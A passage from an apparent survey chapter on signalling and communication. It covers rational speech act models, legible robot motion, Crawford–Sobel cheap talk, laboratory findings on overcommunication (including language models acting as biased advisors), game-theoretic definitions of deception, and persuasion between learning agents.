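If the objects are equally likely, words take no effort to produce and α is 1, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of finding the object. For the blue circle, "blue" gives a chance of ½ and "circle" a chance of 1, so the speaker says "blue" a third of the time.

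| Object | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ |

The speaker says "blue" with probability ½ for the blue square and ⅓ for the blue circle, so a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. The literal listener gives them 0.5 each. The shift is small because this speaker says "blue" for the circle fairly often. If α is 4, the speaker does so only about 6 per cent of the time, and the pragmatic listener is 89 per cent sure of the square.

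The measures from earlier sections show who is responsible for the remaining mistakes. A literal listener guesses among the objects that fit the word. A careless speaker says either true word at random, and a careful one always says the word that would help a literal listener most. A pragmatic listener assumes the speaker is careful.

| Speaker | Information in the word | Success with literal listener | Success with pragmatic listener |
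|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.92 bits | 67% | 67% |
| Careful | 1.58 bits | 83% | 100% |

The careful speaker's word always identifies the object, so information can only be lost when the listener interprets it. A literal listener loses some because "blue" and "square" still look ambiguous to them. The careful speaker and the pragmatic listener form a maximal signalling system without practice, but they must start with a shared vocabulary, and the listener has to be right about how the speaker chooses words.

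Frank and Goodman tested the model on several hundred people online, who placed imaginary bets on which word a speaker would use or which object a speaker meant. To estimate P(s), they asked other participants to guess which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about words and 0.99 with the bets about objects.

Listeners can produce a fit this close without reasoning about the speaker. In *Reevaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2021), Les Sikos and colleagues compared the model with a literal listener that used the same kind of prior probabilities. Across three experiments, the literal listener fitted people's choices just as well. Speakers did choose informative words, but listeners rarely took this into account. In most of the conditions where such reasoning was possible, the full model predicted roughly what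 a literal listener would do, so its high correlation with people's choices was weak evidence of the reasoning. In one-off games with strangers, then, people seem more likely to choose informative words as speakers than to reason about the speaker's choice as listeners.

### Movements that carry a message

A speaker can often swap one word for another easily, but a movement usually has a practical purpose as well. Someone carrying a table with a friend may push it firmly to the left both to move it and to show where it should go. In *The body talks*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues call this *sensorimotor communication*. They distinguish it from mere information transfer by saying that a movement communicates only if it is made partly for somebody to read. The friend also feels pushes made only to get the table through the door, for example, and people who walk or rock side by side often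 synchronize without noticing. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have separated communication from information transfer.

*Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) models how a performer decides whether to make a movement easier to read, and by how much. In its example, a volleyball player can pass left or right, and a teammate tries to work out which. The teammate knows how each pass usually unfolds and infers the pass from the movement so far. To signal a left pass, the player starts with the ordinary range of movements for that pass and filters out those that are also typical of a right pass. A weight sets how strict the filter is. The remaining movements are still left passes but look less like right passes.

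The performer chooses the weight that makes the following total as small as possible:

cost of departing from the ordinary movement + penalty if the teammate would probably not recognise the pass.

The model measures the drawback of exaggeration as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exaggerated movement and the ordinary one. The performer works out the penalty by simulating the teammate's inference and comparing the resulting probability of recognition with a threshold. Signalling is therefore worthwhile in the model only when it helps the joint task enough to justify an awkward movement. Exaggeration can also ruin the action, as when a footballer disguises a penalty kick and misses the goal.

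In a simulation with two reaching movements that overlapped at first, the exaggeration came mainly at the start, when the movements were hardest to tell apart, and faded towards the end. A simulated observer recognised the exaggerated movements sooner.

The main test used data from an earlier experiment in which two people grasped a bottle-like object together, at either the top or the bottom. Only the leader knew which. Leaders raised their hands higher than usual when reaching for the top and kept them lower than usual when reaching for the bottom. The model reproduced these paths almost perfectly with signalling and poorly without it, at least for the part of the movement that Pezzulo and colleagues compared. It fit best when the amount of signalling changed from moment to moment.

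Leaders may have stopped exaggerating because they saw that the follower had understood, or because exaggeration becomes riskier as the hand nears the bottle. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because the modellers chose the amount of signalling to fit the data rather than deriving it from the benefits and drawbacks of signalling. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the account of *how* people exaggerate than for the account of how they decide how much to exaggerate.

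Another simulation, with left, central and right targets, showed that how a performer should exaggerate a reach depends on which targets the observer is considering. Distinguishing a left reach from a central one took a larger and longer deviation than distinguishing it from a right reach. A performer who wrongly thinks the observer has already ruled out the centre will stop signalling too early.

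In the 2013 model, a performer acts and an observer only watches. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) makes the exchange mutual. Each agent keeps probabilities for the shared goal, such as pressing a red or a blue button together, and updates them by watching the other move. *A predictive processing framework for joint action and communication* (Pezzulo, Knoblich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger change. Earlier theories gave each person separate models of what they and their partner would do, whereas this framework gives them *agent-neutral* models, which predict the joint outcome regardless of who brings it about. Communication then works by changing the partner's predictions about that outcome, and partners can swap roles without learning a new model. The proposal is still theoretical, and the paper suggests experiments to test it.

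### Legible and predictable motion

Roboticists have had to solve the same problem for machines that work beside people, and Donnarumma, Dindo and Pezzulo applied their theory of costs and benefits to robots too in *Sensorimotor Communication for Humans and Robots*. The most influential early paper, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), separated two properties that researchers had tended to conflate. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Motion is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Handwriting shows a similar difference, since people use their everyday hand in a diary but write more legibly when somebody else has to read the page.

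Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient movement. If C[ξ] is the cost of a path ξ, such as its length, then

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ]).

For legibility they need a model of the observer's guess. Suppose that the robot's hand has reached point Q, and let V(q, G) be the lowest possible cost of getting from point q to goal G. The probability the observer gives to G is

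P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[path so far] − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(start, G)).

This compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far with the cost of going straight there. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*, where a weight f(t) makes early moments count for more:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

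For example, two equally likely objects might lie one unit to the left and one unit to the right of a line straight ahead from the hand's starting point. If the cost of finishing is half the square of the remaining distance, the odds in favour of the right-hand object are e²ˣ to 1 when the hand is x units to the right of the line. Halfway along the direct path to that object, x is 0.5 and the observer gives the object a probability of 73 per cent. If the hand has swung out to 1 by then, the probability is 88 per cent, and at 2 it is 98 per cent.

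The formula rewards a hand that swings out even further. The path so far costs the same whichever object the robot wants, so this cost cancels when the observer compares the two objects. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) shows that maximising legibility alone can make motion arbitrarily unpredictable. A real observer would suspect that the robot was broken or had some other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore consider only paths whose cost is at or below a limit, C[ξ] ≤ β, and call these paths a *trust region*. In their user studies, optimising for legibility within this region helped people infer the robot's goal. Outside it, people became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

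To test whether legibility and predictability conflict, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated, from 1 to 7, how well each video matched it. The direct path scored 0.8 points higher on average than the exaggerated one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewards early correct answers, the exaggerated path earned 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

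The two properties did conflict for the dot. The paper reports the same for the human, although its printed p-value of 0.28 would not support this and may be a misprint. For HERB, people found the exaggerated path at least as predictable as the direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. The formulas require a cost function that matches the observer's expectations, and for an unfamiliar robot there may be no single function that suits everyone.

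### When the two sides assume different depths of reasoning

In the rational speech act model, a speaker can anticipate the pragmatic listener, a further listener can anticipate that speaker, and so on. According to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), studies of people mostly stop at the literal and pragmatic listeners and the speakers who reason about them. Each side has to guess how many steps of this reasoning the other has taken.

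In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when a robot learns what a human wants from a demonstration but wrongly guesses whether the human is teaching. A *literal* human just does the task well, while a *teaching* human chooses actions that make the goal clear to a robot that assumes demonstrations are literal. A *literal* robot treats everyone as a literal human, and a *pedagogic* robot treats everyone as a teacher.

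In one of their examples, the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teaching human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose that the grass is initially as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and the human keeps to the pavement. The literal robot concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability ⅔, and the pedagogic robot is certain of it. If the human was in fact literal, the pedagogic robot is wrong one time in three. If the human was teaching, the literal robot is right to think the grass is probably forbidden but is less sure than it could be.

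Milli and Dragan prove that one of these mismatches is never better than the other. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and teaching humans, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic robots, and U the payoff they share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to a teaching human. The second holds because a teaching human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal human. So on any task, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

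This does not prove that robots should be literal, because a designer usually has to choose one robot for both kinds of people, and the ranking does not show how large each difference is. In the colour game above, the pragmatic listener does as well as the literal one with a careless speaker and better with a careful one. Taking words literally therefore has no advantage in that game, and the stronger argument for literal robots comes from data.

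Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Each person crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules, and the robot had to infer the right one. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever points a learner scored after watching them. These participants tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

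As the theory predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers, so real teachers must differ from the model.

One difference is that some of them hardly taught at all. The teaching model fit only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. That drop of about ten percentage points is too small to explain the result with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to departures from the model that they could not identify.

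Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help either. Milli and Dragan argue that a model can be better at predicting actions from goals and yet worse at inferring goals from actions. In their artificial example, one model makes nine observed demonstrations four times as probable as another does. But when a robot uses the models to infer the goals, the better predictor gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, while the worse one gives them 0.148. (The paper misprints the second figure.) This happens because the robot wrongly assumes at the start that two goals are equally likely, although one is twice as common in the data, and the worse model's error happens to compensate. With the correct starting probabilities, the better predictor also infers the goals better. If a robot has several faults, fixing only one may still make it worse.

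Researchers have tried to make senders and receivers rely less on a single guess about each other. A speaker program may succeed in training by exploiting the quirks of the listener model it trains with, so *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) tested its speakers on other listeners. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats each player's depth of reasoning as unknown and estimates it from what the player says and chooses.

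More recent work drops the usual assumption in economic models of persuasion that the receiver knows the sender's rule. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the receiver has to estimate the rule from examples, and the sender looks for a rule that will work well given the estimates the receiver is likely to form. Allowing for every possible estimate makes the problem grow exponentially with the number of states, so one of the paper's methods samples the receiver's likely acts instead. The paper also concludes that receivers need more examples to learn a signalling rule than followers in comparable games need to learn a leader's choice of action. A rule that is ideal for a receiver who knows it may therefore be a poor choice for one who has seen it used only a few times.

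### Acknowledgements and clarifying questions

Senders don't have to rely on prediction alone if receivers can answer. The psychologist Herbert Clark and colleagues used the term *grounding* for the process by which people add to their *common ground*, the knowledge they can assume they share. One person presents an idea, and the other gives enough evidence of having understood it. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) simulates this process in a network of 500 agents, who have to work out which of several rival items, such as slang phrases, other agents know. Each agent has a certainty between −1 and 1 for each item, where 1 means complete confidence that others know it. An exchange has four steps.

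1. The sender picks a phrase, favouring those it thinks others know.
2. The receiver accepts or rejects the phrase, and is more likely to accept it if it thinks others know it.
3. The receiver's reply fails to reach the sender with probability ε. The sender then treats the silence as a reply with value γ, which runs from −1 (rejection) to 1 (acceptance).
4. Both agents update their certainties.

In the simulations, the sender's new certainty is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the value of the reply. Suppose both agents start at 0.5 for some phrase. The receiver has about a 92 per cent chance of accepting it, and if it does, its certainty rises to 0.6. If the reply is lost, the sender's certainty falls to 0.2 if it treats silence as rejection, falls to 0.4 if it treats silence as neutral, and rises to 0.6 if it treats silence as acceptance. So even when the receiver accepts a phrase,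 one lost reply can leave the two agents with different ideas of what they share.

Ye and colleagues compared two settings. In one, meant to resemble face-to-face talk, 10 per cent of replies went missing and silence counted as rejection. In the other, meant to resemble online talk, half went missing and silence was neutral. With 16 phrases, the face-to-face agents formed about two groups on average, each with its own common ground, and the online agents formed about twelve. When silence counted as acceptance and there were many phrases, common ground could collapse because senders kept using phrases that nobody had confirmed.

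When silence counted as rejection, the whole population was more likely to agree if half the replies went missing than if only a tenth did. The extra missing replies were counted as rejections, which eliminated most of the phrases, including some that receivers had accepted, and left fewer to disagree about. Agreement in this model means agreeing on which phrases others know, not on what the phrases mean, so two agents who used the same phrase in different senses would count as sharing common ground.

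The content of a reply can reveal such differences. In an example from the paper, Alice mentions a building wall with a picture on it, and Bob answers, "Ah, the street art near the station". His answer shows which wall he has in mind, so Alice can correct him if it is the wrong one. A plain "yes" would have shown only that he thought he had understood.

The model doesn't include clarifying questions, but the colour game shows when they would be worth asking. After hearing "blue" from the speaker with α = 1, the pragmatic listener is 60 per cent sure that the speaker means the blue square. Asking "Do you mean the square?" would remove the doubt. If a correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the listener should ask as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.4. After "circle", the listener already knows which object the speaker means, so a question wouldn't help.

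A listener asks what the speaker means only if they notice that the signal is ambiguous. When a careless speaker says "blue", a listener who is certain that the speaker is careful picks the blue square without asking, and is wrong half the time. A literal listener knows that two objects fit the word, asks which one the speaker means, and picks correctly.

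## When sender and receiver want different things

A pragmatic listener gains by asking why a speaker chose a word, because the speaker wants the listener to pick the right object. If the speaker would rather the listener picked the wrong one, asking why gives the listener reason to doubt the word. Economists study this problem in games of *cheap talk*, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs, don't bind anyone and can't be verified. Lewis's basic game also fits this description, but his sender has no reason to mislead the receiver.

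### Crawford and Sobel's model

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. Only the manager knows how good local conditions are. These determine the right amount of capacity for headquarters, s, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Headquarters chooses an amount a and loses (a − s)². The manager likes running a larger division and loses (a − s − b)², where the *bias* b is the extra capacity she wants. Both want more capacity when conditions are better, so they have some common interest.

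The manager would report s + b if headquarters believed any number she reported. If headquarters expected this and subtracted b, she would report s + 2b, and so on without end. There is no equilibrium in which she reveals s exactly, however small the bias b is.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state is in. If the state is uniformly distributed and losses are squared, we can work out the intervals in a few steps.

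Let the boundaries be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. Headquarters does best by choosing the midpoint of the interval it hears about. A manager whose state lies exactly on a boundary tᵢ must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the interval above, since otherwise managers just to one side of the boundary would switch. Her favourite act, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

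tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12, and four need one below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the manager's advice carries no information.

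Suppose b = 1/20. At most three intervals are possible because 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1, and it is 0.6 for N = 3 but 1.2 for N = 4. With three intervals, the shortest has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one before.

| State | What the manager reports | What headquarters does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | low | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | middle | 0.3 |
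| 0.467 to 1 | high | 0.733 |

The report carries about 1.40 bits. Headquarters responds differently to each of the three reports, so all the information lost is lost in the manager's report. Each interval has to be longer than the one below it because the manager is tempted to report a higher interval than the true one. With three equal intervals, a manager just below 1/3 would want about 0.38 and would report "middle" to get 0.5, which is closer to that than 0.17.

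There are also equilibria with one and two intervals. Headquarters' average loss is 0.083 with one interval, 0.023 with two and 0.016 with three. The manager's average loss is b², or 0.0025, higher in each case, so both sides prefer three intervals. But both would do better if she always told the truth and headquarters believed her. Headquarters' loss would then fall to zero, and the manager's would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025. She can't achieve this by promising to be honest, because once she knows the state she will always want to report a little more.

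Jain and Roy let the manager's bias depend on public news. She wants more extra capacity when demand looks strong, so good news about demand makes her less credible about local conditions. In their main example, if a study fully revealed demand, she could make five distinctions after bad news and none after good news. Headquarters does best by choosing a less precise study, after which she makes four distinctions or two, depending on the result.

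### When an unreliable channel helps

A channel that loses signals can only do harm when the sender and receiver have common interests. In their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) use the following game to show that such a channel can help when interests conflict. The two states are equally likely, and each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

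| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

A sender in state 1 would like the receiver to know it. But if the receiver could tell the states apart, a sender in state 2 would get −1, so it would pretend to be in state 1 to get 1 instead. The receiver therefore ignores all messages and does act 3, which gives both sides 2.

Now suppose the sender can send a message only by a pigeon that gets lost half the time, and releases it only in state 1. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver does act 1. If it doesn't, the sender may be in state 2 or the pigeon may be lost, and act 3 is still a best response. A sender in state 2 now has no reason to pretend to be in state 1, because keeping the pigeon gives a payoff of 2 for certain, while releasing it gives 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sender and receiver each get an average payoff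 of 2.25, and the pigeon conveys about 0.31 bits, whereas a reliable one would convey none. Blume and colleagues doubt that a laboratory experiment would show this benefit, because people in such games already communicate more than theory predicts.

### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in an experiment where the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender saw the state and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. According to Blume and colleagues, messages became less informative as the two sides' preferences moved apart, as the theory predicts. But even when preferences differed so much that messages should have conveyed no information, senders told the truth more often and receivers trusted them more than the theory predicts, which economists call *overcommunication*.

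One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender exploits that belief, a level-1 receiver corrects for this, and a level-2 sender exaggerates further to offset the correction. For example, suppose the states run from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to choose one higher than the state.

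| Sender | Messages in states 1 to 5 | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Level 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1.92 bits |
| Level 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1.37 bits |

A receiver who knows the sender's level can undo the exaggeration except at the top of the scale. The sender has no number higher than "5" to send, so several states share that message and the receiver can't tell them apart.

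Cai and Wang assigned 75 per cent of their players to a type, requiring more than 60 per cent of a player's choices to fit it. Few players were at level 0, and most classified senders were at level 1 or 2. The most common types of receiver were level 2 and those who responded well to senders' actual behaviour. With a large bias, a level-2 sender says "9" in every state, and "9" was by far the most common message. Standard equilibrium theory doesn't predict this, because an uninformative sender could just as well say "3" every time.

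The mixture of levels also helps explain why average payoffs were close to equilibrium payoffs despite the extra information. Truthful senders often met suspicious receivers, and trusting receivers often met senders who exaggerated. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, only the sellers knew the quality of an asset, and buyers who trusted the sellers' claims often bid more than it was worth.

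Another explanation is that people dislike lying. Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes in a game with five states and found that their pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies. This could be a sign of guilt or of mental effort. Wood fitted a model to data from similar games and found that honesty and limited reasoning both played a role, with limited reasoning the more important. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports overcommunication again among players in Taiwan, but play came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three states. This too suggests that difficulty is part of the explanation, since a dislike of lying should matter in both games.

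Inexperience cannot explain every departure from equilibrium. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle had people play a game in which a sender in one state wanted to be recognised and a sender in another wanted to imitate them. In the last five of 40 rounds, senders in the first state still always got their favourite act, although no equilibrium of the game allows it. However, in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) found that when two senders competed, exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down. The predicted intervals have been hard to find in any of these games. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) conclude that 25 years of experiments support the prediction that conflict reduces information, but give little or no support to the equilibria meant to explain it.

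Language models overcommunicate even more than people do. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 82 per cent of the available information on average, compared with 18 per cent in the most informative equilibrium. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. The receiver was a program fitted to pairs of messages and states, so it learned to subtract the bias, and the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

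The models with stronger reasoning could nevertheless use intervals when a prompt told them how many intervals the equilibrium had. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven correct intervals to six decimal places in 80 per cent of its messages. The receiver program at first read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and "[0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, so it recovered only 17 per cent of the available information. A corrected program recovered 54 per cent from the same messages.

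### How much common interest communication needs

Crawford and Sobel's sender always wants a little more than the receiver does, which is only one kind of conflict. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, sampled conflicts of many kinds. They measured common interest by how far sender and receiver agree in ranking the acts. Three acts form three pairs, and in each state the two agents may disagree about which act in a pair is better. The measure is

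C = 1 − (average number of disagreements per state) / 3.

If the sender and receiver disagree about two pairs in state 1, none in state 2 and two in state 3, the average is 4/3 and C is about 0.56. C ranges from 0, when their rankings of the acts are exactly opposite in every state, to 1, when their rankings are identical in every state.

For each of the ten possible values of C, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith generated 1,500 games with random payoffs and simulated the replicator dynamics from 1,000 starting points in each game, 15 million runs in all. They counted a run as communication if, at its end, the acts carried more than 0.001 bits of information about the states. The share of such runs rose steadily with C, from very few at 0 to the great majority at 1. Even perfect agreement did not guarantee communication. In 165 of the 1,500 games with C = 1, one act was best in every state, so receivers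 had no use for signals.

The measure ignores the sizes of the payoffs, and the threshold for communication is low. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how often some information gets through than of how much does. Still, the gradual rise suggests that there is no minimum level of common interest below which communication always collapses. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, communication always collapses when the bias reaches 1/4.

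About ten thousand runs with C = 0 ended in communication, at most 2 per cent of the total. None of these populations settled into an equilibrium. Receivers used the signals in ways that hurt senders, senders changed their code in response, and receivers adapted to the new code. In one game, this cycle kept the information flowing from states to acts between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. In another, the populations changed chaotically and the flow often reached the maximum of 1.58 bits, because the two sides took turns exploiting each other.

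These cases are fragile. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added mutation to the model, communication at C = 0 disappeared. The chaotic game reached 1.58 bits only because the simulation tracked strategies so rare that no real population would contain them. The lowest value of C at which evolution led to a stable informative equilibrium was 0.22.

### What counts as deception

A biased sender may want the receiver to believe something false, but a receiver who knows the sender's rule is hard to fool. Suppose the manager says "conditions are perfect" whenever the state is above 0.467. By the ordinary meaning of the words, she is nearly always lying. But headquarters knows her rule, so it understands her to mean "high" and chooses 0.733, the best act given that report.

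Sobel therefore defines lying and deception separately. As Blume and colleagues explain, a sender *lies* by sending a message that they believe is false, given its prior meaning. They *deceive* if another message would have led the receiver to an act that was better for the receiver. By this definition, the manager deceives headquarters when the state is less than b above either of the two boundaries, which happens 10 per cent of the time. At 0.48, for example, "high" leads to 0.733, while "middle" would have led to 0.3, which is closer to the state.

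Skyrms defines deception using probabilities, without requiring messages to have a prior meaning. A signal is *misleading* if it raises the probability of a state that does not hold or lowers the probability of the one that does. A misleading signal is *deceptive* if the sender does better than they would have if the receiver had known the true state. Martínez examines Skyrms's example, a game with three equally likely states. The sender's payoff is again listed first.

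| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2 and signal 2 in state 3. The receiver answers signal 1 with act 3 and signal 2 with act 2. When state 1 holds, signal 1 raises the probability of state 2 from a third to a half, so it is misleading. It is also deceptive, because the sender gets 10 instead of the 2 they would get from a receiver who knew the state. The same is true in state 2. Under Sobel's definition, signal 1 is deceptive in state 2, where signal 2 would have given the receiver 10 instead of 8, but not in state 1, where signal 2 would have given the receiver nothing.

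Martínez accepts that Skyrms's definition captures part of what we mean by deception, but objects to calling such a sender manipulative. The receiver averages 8.67 in this equilibrium, and would average 6.67 by always doing act 2 without signals. In another equilibrium, the receiver always gets 10 and the sender averages only 4.67. Martínez argues that if we call the sender manipulative in the first equilibrium, we must also call the receiver manipulative in the second.

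Martínez's alternative is to judge the whole channel from states to acts. It extends the rate-distortion method to two agents by giving each its own measure of error. If p is an agent's payoff for some act in some state, that agent's error is

d = (highest payoff − p) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

Given a limit on each agent's average error, the method finds the smallest I(S; A) that keeps both agents within their limits, or shows that no channel can do so. Both equilibria are efficient channels, meaning that neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. The equilibrium that favours the sender has average errors of 0 for the sender and 0.133 for the receiver, and the one that favours the receiver has average errors of 0.533 for the sender and 0 for the receiver.

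A compromise halfway between them gives the sender an average of 7.33 and the receiver 9.33. One way to reach it is for the sender to use signals to recommend acts, choosing act 3 in 70 per cent of cases in state 1 and 30 per cent in state 2, and the receiver's favourite act otherwise. Recommending act 3 in state 2 is still deceptive by Skyrms's definition, because it lowers the probability of state 2 from 33 to 30 per cent and gets the sender 10 instead of 2. So a signal can be deceptive even as part of an arrangement that balances both sides' interests.

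The example supports Martínez's point that single signals don't show whether one side is exploiting the other. It gives weaker support to the idea that self-interested agents would cooperate this way because, as Martínez acknowledges, the compromise is not an equilibrium. In state 1 the sender gets 10 by recommending act 3 but only 2 by recommending act 1, so they would never recommend act 1. The compromise would last only if something bound the sender to it in advance.

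### Advice from agents that learn

*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies learning agents where the sender commits to a signalling rule before it sees the state. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion* to distinguish it from cheap talk.

In the simpler experiment, a professor writes recommendations for students, a third of whom are strong. A recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. In theory, the professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then equally likely to be strong or weak, which is just enough for the recruiter to be willing to hire.

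The learning professors mostly settled on either recommending all the strong students and 45 per cent of the weak ones, or recommending none of the strong students and 55 per cent of the weak ones. The second rule is the first with the two signals swapped, so both carry about 0.29 bits of information about the student's quality, out of a possible 0.92. The professor earned 0.54 per student on average and the recruiter 0.06.

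In the other experiment, a receiver that valued only apples moved around a grid of 100 squares collecting apples and diamonds. The sender saw the whole grid and recommended each move. Before each episode, it chose the probability that its advice would serve the receiver's interest instead of its own. The sender valued each apple at cos θ and each diamond at sin θ, so the angle θ set how far its interests diverged from the receiver's. At 0° it wanted only apples, at 90° only diamonds, and at 180° it lost a point for every apple.

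| Angle | Receiver's reward when it sees about 10% of the grid | Apples, diamonds collected | Receiver's reward when it sees about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 53.7 | 74.8, 3.9 | 53.7 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 53.3, 45.1 | 46.6 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 31.3, 62.4 | 43.3 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 14.6, 68.5 | 35.3 |
| 180° | −6.2 | 14.6, 68.3 | 31.8 |
| No advice | −20.8 | | 11.7 |

As the sender's and receiver's interests diverged, the sender's advice led a receiver with poor sight away from apples and towards diamonds. The sender typically learned to give only advice that served itself. The receiver still did better by following this advice than by wandering on its own, so the sender didn't need to offer anything better. A receiver that saw more could do without bad advice, and the sender generally gave it more useful advice as long as the angle between their interests was below 90°.

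Sreenivas and Larson derive how much honest advice a sender should offer. Let U be what the receiver earns alone, V_R what it earns from advice in its own interest, and V_S what it earns from advice in the sender's interest. The sender should give honest advice with probability

(U − V_S) / (V_R − V_S),

or never, if this is negative. The receiver then earns just enough to make listening worthwhile. But at 90° the receiver with better sight earned 35.3, far more than the 11.7 it earned alone. The formula assumes that the receiver either follows all the advice or none of it, whereas the agent in the experiment could decide at each move. It could head for an apple that it saw and take advice when it saw none.

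Sreenivas and Larson also let the sender demand a share of the receiver's reward. This payment gave the sender an interest in apples and changed its advice as well. At 60°, the receiver with poor sight collected 46 apples instead of 31, but the sender took so much of the reward that the receiver's own earnings fell from 11.0 to 3.8.

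## Trained agents whose messages are not heeded

Sreenivas and Larson's receivers could have good reason to ignore the sender, because its interests often differed from theirs. But agents that learn by trial and error often ignore each other's messages even when they share every reward. In 2019, researchers described a stranger case, in which agents' messages revealed what they were about to do but their partners ignored the messages.

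### How agents acquire messages

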